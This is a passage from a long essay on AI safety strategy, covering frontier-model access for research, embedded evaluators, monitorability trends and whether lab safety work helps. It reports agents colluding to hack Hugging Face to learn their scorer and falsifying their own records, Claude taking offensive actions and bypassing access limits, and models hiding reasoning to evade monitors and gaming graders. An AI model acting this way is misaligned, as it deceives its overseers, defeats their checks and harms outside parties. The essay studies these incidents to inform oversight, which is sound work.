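| Engels and Nanda | Deleting bad examples often fails to remove a trait | Training data and repeated runs | No | Yes |
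| Højmark and colleagues | o3 followed its grader more closely as training went on | Checkpoints | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A long-running model fails in ways that existing tests miss | Use of an unreleased model | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Penalizing written reasoning makes hacking quieter, not rarer | Training logs and a comparison run | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Better text prediction goes with more silent reasoning | Models from many stages and designs | No | Yes |
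| Apollo Research | A framework for how traits spread in training | Repeated runs, possible with open models | No | No |

So one of the eight studies needed the newest model, and five needed a lab's cooperation. Each count could arguably be one higher. The March study of written reasoning may also have needed cooperation, since it involved OpenAI, which doesn't show customers its models' full reasoning. The November study found a trend that a series of older models could also show, but measuring how far the trend has gone takes the latest models. Either way, more of the studies needed a lab's cooperation than needed the newest model.

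The sample is small, and companies choose what to publish. They report some of what they learn from new models only in the documents that accompany a release. Højmark and colleagues cite one case, in which Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the episodes it sampled, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being graded, though the model never said so. A fuller list would probably have more entries in the "yes" columns.

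The table also supports Amodei's view of the 2023 letter. Five of the eight findings concern models that reason in writing or work independently for long periods, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. If every lab had stopped at GPT-4, researchers could not have done those five studies, or could have done them only on crude imitations of such models.

### What existing models have left to teach

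Advocates of a halt reply to the access argument that researchers can gain new knowledge without the next model. Michael Dickens, who wants a frontier company to shut down as a warning to the world, says that many kinds of safety research don't need frontier models and that researchers still have plenty to study in existing ones. He adds that a company that stopped building could make deals with other companies for access to their latest models. If it didn't want to close entirely, he suggests, it could spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out.

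Further evidence for the first point came in October 2026, when Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, could control its written reasoning better than any current model. This ability matters for safety, but nobody knew about it for months after Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

The second point is harder to rely on. A company that has stopped building has less to offer its former competitors in return for access to their models, and they may not want it to find problems in their products. Dickens's suggestion works best if a government requires companies to share access, or if every company has stopped and none is protecting a lead. But outsiders have negotiated useful access. Apollo Research got checkpoints of o3, and METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected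 more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

A change of design could make existing models less informative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a *looped* model, meaning it passes its internal state through the same layers several times and can do more work before it writes a word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines whether more loops make a model harder to monitor. It identifies only one open model family, Ouro, that reasons well enough for the study and allows the number of loops to be varied. Outsiders can therefore study the design OpenAI may be using only in a family of much smaller models. A halt wouldn't make this worse, since Astra already exists. It would also stop labs from introducing other new designs in more capable models while researchers were still studying this one.

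MIRI's more basic objection is that if a dangerous behavior exists only in models strong enough to be dangerous, researchers have to create the danger to study it. The argument for access to frontier models is most persuasive for behaviors that appear well before a model could do irreversible harm. For behaviors that appear only once a model could do such harm, the argument explains why researchers lack knowledge but offers no safe way to get it.

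### Access without building

Since September 2026 the labs have been trying an arrangement that separates studying frontier models from building them. Amodei wanted *embedded evaluators* from outside a company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

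Anthropic announced the first placements on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from METR received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research describes its arrangement as a pilot.

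In principle, this could meet the need shown in the table. Someone with an employee's access to training could examine checkpoints and logs without working for a frontier company or building a rival model. But checking a company's work is a different job from open-ended research. Six people keeping up with a frontier company's training will probably have little time for projects like Engels and Nanda's, which retrained models to trace a single trait. They would also need a share of the company's compute, which its product and research teams also want.

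The publication limits matter more for research than for oversight. An evaluator can tell the public that a company broke a promise without revealing how it trains its models. But a finding about what causes a trait in a model may be useful to others only if it includes the training details, which companies are most likely to treat as confidential.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026) ran into this problem in *Beneficial Trait RL* when they tried to reproduce an OpenAI result. OpenAI had reported that using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behavior on a range of alignment tests. It hadn't released its scenarios or training data, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own. They trained for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts in all. They reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI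 but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough or that the newer models had less room to improve. With OpenAI's data, they could have tested the first explanation.

Also, no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue these arrangements, and a company might be most tempted to narrow them just when a serious problem appears. A government could require access during a halt as easily as during continued development, provided the halt preserved the companies' models, checkpoints and logs. Read strictly, the Sanders–Casar bill could require the destruction of some of the models researchers most want to study.

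### Problems nobody has seen yet

The table can't show whether stronger models will have new problems, because research on existing models finds only the problems those models have. OpenAI's long-running model is the one clear case of a new model failing in new ways. One case in eight is too little evidence to predict how often this will happen or how bad the next case will be.

Researchers can get a little evidence on this question by checking, when a new model fails in an unfamiliar way, whether older models already showed a milder form of the same failure. If they usually did, people studying current models have a reasonable chance of noticing problems in later ones early, though a remedy that works on a weak system may not work on a strong one.

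The o3 study is close to such a test, with mixed results. The earlier checkpoint already followed the grader somewhat, with a gap of 16 points, which in hindsight looks like a warning. But a researcher with only that checkpoint would have seen a model that usually kept its promises, whatever it had learned about the grader. The researcher could not have predicted from those figures that more of the same training would make the gap nearly five times as large.

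## Will failures show up in time to be fixed?

The faint early sign in o3 would help developers if they had years to work out what it meant, but it would be worthless if nobody could stop the next model. Almost everyone in this debate expects AI to fail in some ways before any takeover. The two camps disagree about whether developers will learn enough from those early failures to prevent a fatal one.

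### Gradual danger or a single attempt

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book skips the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In that period, developers could use vast amounts of AI labor on alignment, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. People would first align a system a little below human level, then work with it to align a human-level one, and so on upward.

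Fixing failures as they appear requires time between advances in AI capability. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He gives a much larger jump a 10–20% chance. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Asterisk*, makes a similar case for gradual change. If AIs become more inclined to seek power over several years, people will have many chances to catch them.

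Rob Bensinger, a co-author of *The Problem*, replied to MacAskill that the book's argument doesn't need sudden progress, and compared slower progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. In the book's disaster story, AI stalls at about human level. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. One day the army is large enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day are weak evidence of what he will do after it. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and train him to stop wondering whether a coup would succeed, he would have tested that training only on a general too weak to try.

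Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are ten generations of AI between now and superintelligence, and alignment carries over from each to the next 95% of the time. The chance that it carries over all ten times is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If developers notice and repair nine out of ten failures before they build the next generation, each step goes wrong only 0.5% of the time, and the chance of getting through all ten rises to about 95%. If repairs become impossible after the seventh generation, that chance falls to about 83%. Small steps therefore help mainly because they give developers a chance to repair failures. But losing the ability to repair failures isn't enough to produce MIRI's 90% chance of extinction unless the late steps are also very likely to fail.

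MIRI considers present alignment work relevant but insufficient. In his answer to Bensinger, MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that it would stay insufficient with help from AI, extra time gained by keeping AIs under control, and perhaps bargains with misaligned ones. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1–10%. Bensinger had first thought MacAskill wanted governments not to intervene in the AI race, but MacAskill denied this and said the option to slow down would be extremely valuable.

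### What each side should expect to see

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of the questions the book leaves open. The events of 2026 bear on this question, but both sides expected AI systems to misbehave, so what happened afterward is more informative than the misbehavior itself.

If MacAskill is right, failures should appear while the damage is still small, and developers should be able to find what caused them. Stronger models should then show fewer failures of the same kind. Oversight would have to improve about as fast as the models do.

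Bensinger expects developers to suppress a behavior without understanding it, and something similar to come back in a setting the patch didn't cover. He also expects companies to carry on after each mishap. MIRI's central prediction, that alignment will fail at the point where a system could overpower humanity, can't be tested safely. Evidence about the present can only make it more or less plausible.

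### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI risk.

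The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had already found a general way to produce them. Many had tasks that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

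There is a good case that this warning came in time. Nobody was hurt, and investigators could work out the agents' motives from their written reasoning. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. Gradualists hope for this sequence, in which a failure does little damage and the next model is better aligned.

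Someone who shares MIRI's premises will ask what kept the damage small. OpenAI had trained its models not to do this sort of thing, and the agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues say activity fell because many agents' runs had ended and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents falsified records to deceive the scorer, not people. Cotra thinks they could easily have tried to deceive people as well, and she isn't sure the world will get another warning this clear.

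So the two sides can agree on every fact about the attack and still weigh it differently. It was a failure of control, as any warning shot is, but it came early enough to study. Gradualists give more weight to the timing, while advocates of a halt give more weight to the failure, because the developer of a far more capable system would have to prevent every failure like it.

The behavior of later models is better evidence, and Astra's improvement favors the gradualists if it is real. But OpenAI is judging its own model, and a model that had become better at recognizing tests might also look better aligned. Better security wouldn't resolve this concern. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

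Developers also learn less from a warning if nobody finds its cause. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and covered about a week of activity. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. As The Decoder reported, outsiders would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would retrain models with parts of the data removed, which requires access that outside researchers rarely have.

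### Milder incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents that summer were less serious. In its September assessment, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which didn't coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop the task. But when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

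Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases on 9 October. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on its access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the real-world impact was minimal and the cases were significantly less severe than the earlier ones.

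Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also built an automated filter that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt before it runs and alerts a person.

The gradualist can point out that Anthropic found these failures, published them and responded while they were minor. But the response wasn't always quick, and the Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false tip "unacceptable". The measures also fit Bensinger's description of shallow patches, since they restrict what Claude can do without changing what it tries to do. Removing web access prevents harm during a test but doesn't show how the model would behave with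 access, which many customers give it.

### Monitoring gets harder

An incident is useful as a warning only if somebody notices it. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, predicted that monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning would become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties monitoring depends on were already weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

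One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without showing any work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulations, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

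UK AISI still considers monitors useful. Models had trouble keeping something out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests also used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide things in ordinary use. But AISI saw no sign that the trend toward models being harder to monitor would reverse by itself. In the accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it wrote that "Alignment is not solved" and that oversight therefore matters more than ever.

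This finding weakens the gradualist case more than the attack on Hugging Face does. In the ten-generation example, almost all the benefit of gradual progress came from noticing failures. If monitoring becomes less effective as models improve, developers will notice fewer failures just as the failures become more serious. Gradualists can reply that the problem surprised no one, because researchers predicted it in May and had measured it by December, but it is still not fixed.

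### What OpenAI's chief scientist concluded

Pachocki had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier. On 6 September he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment" for superintelligence, as Axios reported.

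Pachocki thinks the hardest part of alignment is generalization, meaning whether values that a model learns in training will guide it in situations unlike any it has met. He describes two main training methods and a weakness in each:

- Developers can reward a model for behaving well while it practices tasks. This works in the average case, but it depends on how many situations the training covers. In the July attack, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that violated the spirit of their training.
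- Developers can also build on good examples in the text from which a model first learns. But if they then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts into excuses for reaching them.

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization, and Pachocki doubts anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. So developers have to test whether their methods worked. OpenAI has done this mainly by reading the model's reasoning, but Pachocki says the company can rely on that less and less.

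His essay supports parts of both cases. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. But he also thinks that alignment has usually advanced alongside AI in general, and that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. OpenAI plans to address the theoretical gap by building an automated researcher and working with it on alignment.

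### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI systems can do the research quickly enough, developers might find causes and test remedies before the next generation arrives. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous", but their statements and MacAskill's proposal suggest roughly four stages:

| Model trusted | Work it does | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Today's agents | Write code and run experiments | Researchers, who choose the questions and judge the results |
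| An automated researcher at about human level | Designs alignment experiments and interprets them | Researchers, helped by other models and by monitoring |
| A model somewhat better than people | Works out how to train its successor | Mainly earlier models that people already trust |
| A superintelligence | Helps supervise itself and later systems | Other AI systems, whose reports people have to rely on |

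OpenAI was still close to the first stage in September. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the tasks on which its agents worked successfully for four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once. Very little of the work researchers handed over was high-level planning. Researchers don't have to trust a model much at this stage, because they can rerun an experiment or read the code.

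There is now evidence that models can choose experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight open-ended AI research tasks for models and for 24 human experts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. The main measure was how efficiently each used computing power:

efficiency = (compute the best expert needed to reach a score) ÷ (compute the model needed to reach the same score)

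The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' efficiency at matching a good human result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their best results, measured without regard to compute, has kept improving at the old rate.

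These tasks came with a numerical score and quick feedback, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to verify. The topics included training models to resist prompts meant to make them misbehave, so researchers can score some alignment work this way, though much of the rest has no agreed score.

A model's failures are easier to catch in mathematics, where proofs can be checked reliably. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check that each step follows from the ones before it. Even a dishonest model can't get an invalid step past a sound checker.

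No such program can check the claim that a training method will keep a superintelligence honest once it could take over, because that system doesn't exist and nobody can safely create the situation. Experts can read the argument for the claim and try the method on weaker models. But then they have to judge whether the result will carry over to stronger ones, which is the question they wanted the AI to answer.

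The lack of a checker could also leave alignment further behind. If AI makes the easily checked share *c* of a field's work go ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole field goes 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/10) times as fast. With a share of 90% for capabilities research and 50% for alignment research, capabilities research would go about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. Both shares are invented, but Pachocki says that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than other skills. In the earlier example, where forty years of alignment research had to fit into five, AI could close the gap only if no more than an eighth of the work still went at human speed.

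Some alignment research might become mathematics. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was AISI's chief scientist, has co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, partly to try this. He thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. People would still have to judge whether the assumptions in a proof describe a real AI system.

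### The step past human supervision

The third stage is the difficult one because the models become better than the people supervising them. In June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the leading companies have broadly similar plans. They try to give models good character, have models help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behavior. He thinks this could work but doesn't see a strong argument that it will. All the companies' evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when models pass that level.

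Irving has seen training generalize badly on a small scale. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still behaved well on factual questions, but it would readily write horribly racist poems. The developers could see the problem and retrain the model, which may not be possible after a serious failure in a much stronger model.

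Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since around 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought then that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would generalize to good behavior as it grew. Irving accepts that generalization may improve as models do, but he thinks companies depend on it too much. He wants governments to slow development now.

Bensinger is more pessimistic about the third stage. He expects an AI slightly better than people to be stumped, work against its supervisors, be confidently wrong, or visibly make no progress. He argues that a system too limited to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably also too limited to solve alignment. This is uncertain, because a model might be very good at one kind of research and poor at reflecting on its own goals. Opus 5.5 can already outdo experts at choosing some experiments, and as far as anyone knows it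 has not formed plans of its own.

Bensinger also asks supporters of the plan what result would convince them it wasn't working, and how long governments would then have to respond. Pachocki comes closest to an answer when he says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed and that confidence in safety has to limit it, but he doesn't say how much confidence is enough. Irving hopes theory can supply a clearer signal. Proof that an alignment method runs into a fundamental obstacle above human level would give developers a reason to abandon it before they built a system on which it could fail.

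## Does safety work inside a lab reduce the danger?

If theory did produce such a warning, someone inside a company would have to act on it. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers who largely agreed about the danger made different choices about staying at the company. Jacob Coxon resigned on the 8th and left the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" but stayed.

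Coxon had researched model training for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build this technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his complaints that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

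Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, though he believes Anthropic "is trying its best". His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that Anthropic's more senior employees worry more. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

People who leave AI labs and people who stay can have much the same fears. They disagree about whether careful people inside a company make AI less dangerous overall, as the substitution and influence arguments assume. Critics say safety work can backfire by making AI more useful, hiding misalignment, or giving a company a good reputation while its staff keep quiet.

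### Making AI more useful

The historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human ratings immediately instead of simulated ones. Geoffrey Irving's team finished a first version for language models in 2019. Another team later put the method into OpenAI's products, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022.

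Critics think RLHF research helped start the commercial race. One critic, replying to Christiano's defense of it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT's success did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra research investment.

Christiano disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. He thought OpenAI could have got very similar results by training a model to imitate good conversations. It mattered more, he thought, that anyone could try ChatGPT easily and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that withholding useful methods would slow progress at first but create an overhang, making later progress more abrupt.

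Christiano added that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done something equivalent without him. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so an argument strong enough to stop Christiano might have stopped Schulman too. This is a weakness in the substitution argument, which works when the person who would take your place doesn't share your worries. For years, many of the people who could have done this work did share them.

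Anthropic's early history is some evidence for Christiano's side. The company had trained Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it, and the race began later that year with OpenAI's ChatGPT. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the two companies' progress on chatbots wasn't independent.

### Hiding a problem instead of fixing it

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened some of its users. A participant in a 2026 LessWrong discussion thought the improvements between Sydney and the final GPT-4 were only superficial. The participant argued that if alignment researchers had refused to keep patching such failures, customers would have stayed away and commercial progress would have halted.

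Another participant expected the companies to have hired less responsible people to do the patching. The two then argued over xAI, which has had few alignment researchers. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI still released a stronger model a day later. One participant blamed such failures for Grok's lack of customers, while the other pointed out that xAI had entered the market late and didn't have the best product.

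There is better evidence that training can hide misbehavior. In Google's accidental experiment, a penalty on written reasoning led a model to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. A safety team judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved.

Christiano replies to this objection that developers can still train models without RLHF and study them. In another LessWrong discussion, someone proposed a test along these lines, in which a lab trains copies of a model, each with one safety method left out. If the copy without RLHF starts talking about plans to hack the company's servers, RLHF was probably hiding a serious problem. Outsiders could run this test on small open models, but only the developer has the data and compute to run it on a frontier model. The test doesn't improve safety if the company finds a problem and releases the patched model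 anyway.

### Reputation and silence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed the third worry when he took a job at Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He joined anyway, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

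Carlsmith worried that people would take his new job at Anthropic as an endorsement of the company, so he published his disagreements with it. He also agreed with the company in advance that he could write freely about AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He needs its approval only to write about his work there. To limit the influence of money, he planned to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave even if his Anthropic shares lost their value.

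These are sensible precautions, but Carlsmith was already a well-known writer, and a junior engineer may not get the same terms. Carlsmith also expected informal social pressure that no agreement could remove. He had no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic employs too many of the field's safety researchers, which could make the whole field reluctant to criticize the company, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem.

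Anthropic used to restrict criticism through secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since discontinued and no longer enforces. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026. In a letter quoted by CNN (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

Staff at frontier companies now say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. Hubinger and Marks did so in September, and more than 1,300 people had signed the July statement on pacing. So working at a lab doesn't necessarily stop people from speaking about the general danger, but it is harder to tell whether they would speak as freely about a particular decision by their employer.

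### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

A good reputation does more harm if a company gained it through promises it later dropped. Critics say Anthropic did this when it began to release the most capable models. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones.

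Not everyone had this impression. One employee, who had looked into Anthropic's strategy before joining, recalled a much vaguer plan to think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety research.

Anthropic's early statements support the vaguer version. *Core views on AI safety* described holding Claude back but didn't promise to stay behind competitors. Critics quote an earlier remark that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", but this expresses an intention and doesn't set a rule. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks".

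Carlsmith thinks the early reluctance was genuine because Anthropic gave something up for it. He distinguishes breaking a promise from benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way, though he says a broken promise would be a reason to trust Anthropic's other commitments less. The public record shows the reluctance and the later change. If Amodei promised more, he did so in private conversations, and the published accounts of them come from the people he was talking to. Investors and recruits may have been misled even if he made no such promise, since several careful listeners heard a commitment that Anthropic didn't think it had made.

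### What only insiders can do

Outsiders can invent an alignment method, but someone at the company has to build it into the next model. Insiders can also run experiments that few others can afford. One safety researcher on LessWrong said the most exciting experiments would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented chips and would need many attempts.

Insiders can learn of incidents before the public does, but only if the company notices them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that OpenAI took weeks to discover some of its agents' hacks in 2026. Insiders' access to information also depends on seniority, and companies are likely to restrict it further as the stakes rise.

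Insiders who learn of something dangerous can refuse to work on it. OpenAI's history shows that this power is strong and that staff may use it against caution. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, citing a lack of trust in him, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did. People who wanted more caution had less success. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the superintelligence team, resigned the next year. Lawfare quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

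Threatening to leave may also become less effective. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expected companies to stop needing additional employees within 3 to 24 months because AI would do the work. Others suggested that safety researchers use their leverage while they have it, by jointly threatening to leave unless their company worked much harder for an international agreement.

Finally, an insider can warn the public. But a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, since the company can then keep them away from sensitive work. Any single piece of evidence may be too ambiguous to persuade outsiders, and an insider who waits for better evidence may wait too long.

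### How much acceleration would cancel the benefit

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a careful lab's work cuts the total risk of catastrophe by 5%, and each month by which the lab's presence brings forward dangerous AI raises the total risk by 1%. If the risk would be 20% without the lab, its safety work removes one percentage point and each month of acceleration puts back a fifth of a point. The lab breaks even at five months:

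break-even months = (share of risk removed by the lab's work) ÷ (share of risk added per month)

The starting risk doesn't affect the answer. If each month of speedup adds only half a percent to the risk, the lab can speed up AI development by ten months before it does net harm. If its safety work removes only 2% of the risk and each month adds 1%, the limit is two months.

No one has measured the benefit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious of his plans and 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. If he is roughly right, effort greatly reduces the risk, and 5% could be too low for a lab that changed how the whole industry behaved. But his estimates compare entire scenarios with different amounts of political will, so they can't be used to isolate what one lab adds.

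One LessWrong user judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal capabilities but that Anthropic spent much more on practical alignment work. Anthropic's models were harder to trick into misbehaving, but the user saw nothing like a tenfold difference in overall safety. That summer's incidents were also milder at Anthropic, though this could partly reflect which tests each company happened to run.

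The estimates of acceleration rest on just as little evidence. Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If each month of acceleration adds 1% to the risk, those few days would add about a tenth of a percent, so even a small safety benefit would outweigh them. His critic's $10 billion estimate would imply a larger effect, but nobody has converted it into months. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only days, which suggests that one company's short delays hardly matter. But a strong competitor that pushes everyone else to move faster for five years could easily matter more.

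The value of a lost month is the least certain number, because it depends on what people would have done with the time. If Amodei is right that today's models are a gold mine for alignment research, an extra month now is worth much more than one in 2020 was. But if Christiano's overhang argument is right, a month gained by holding back is worth less, because part of it may disappear when development speeds up again.

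Carlsmith feels worse about a world in which Anthropic didn't exist than about the present one. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, but is less sure than he would like to be. He notes that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be building models at OpenAI, and others might be working for regulators.

An employee's effect on the danger can also differ from the company's. Someone who checks models for deception may add almost nothing to the models' capabilities, and could do good even at a company that does net harm. A researcher who makes training more efficient would need to believe much more strongly that the company does good overall. Coxon's specialty, pretraining, was closer to the second kind of work.

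### The debate on quitting

When Coxon resigned, he also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

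Researchers had resigned with similar warnings for years but reached far fewer people. Lambert thinks Coxon's warning spread because the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had already made the public uneasy. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. Resigning can therefore have a large effect, but much of that effect depends on events the person resigning can't control.

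People on LessWrong debated whether safety researchers should quit because their work prevents small disasters. The argument is that governments may need to see such warning shots before they agree to a halt, so preventing them could delay the response that would avert a fatal failure.

The head of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, saw some merit in this argument but disagreed. He said that the next incident might kill people, and that less careful companies would probably cause warning shots anyway. He also said that if the safety researchers all left, alignment research during a later pause might have to rely on less useful and less trustworthy models. He disclosed that many of his program's graduates work at frontier companies, so he had an obvious incentive to find the argument wrong.

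A member of OpenAI's alignment team advised people to distrust any plan that makes things worse now so that they can be better later. He wrote that people who try this usually only make things worse. He said that safety staff at OpenAI didn't feel powerless and that people across the company had heard the recent warnings "loud and clear". He didn't expect outsiders to take his word for it, and hoped the company's actions would show improvement.

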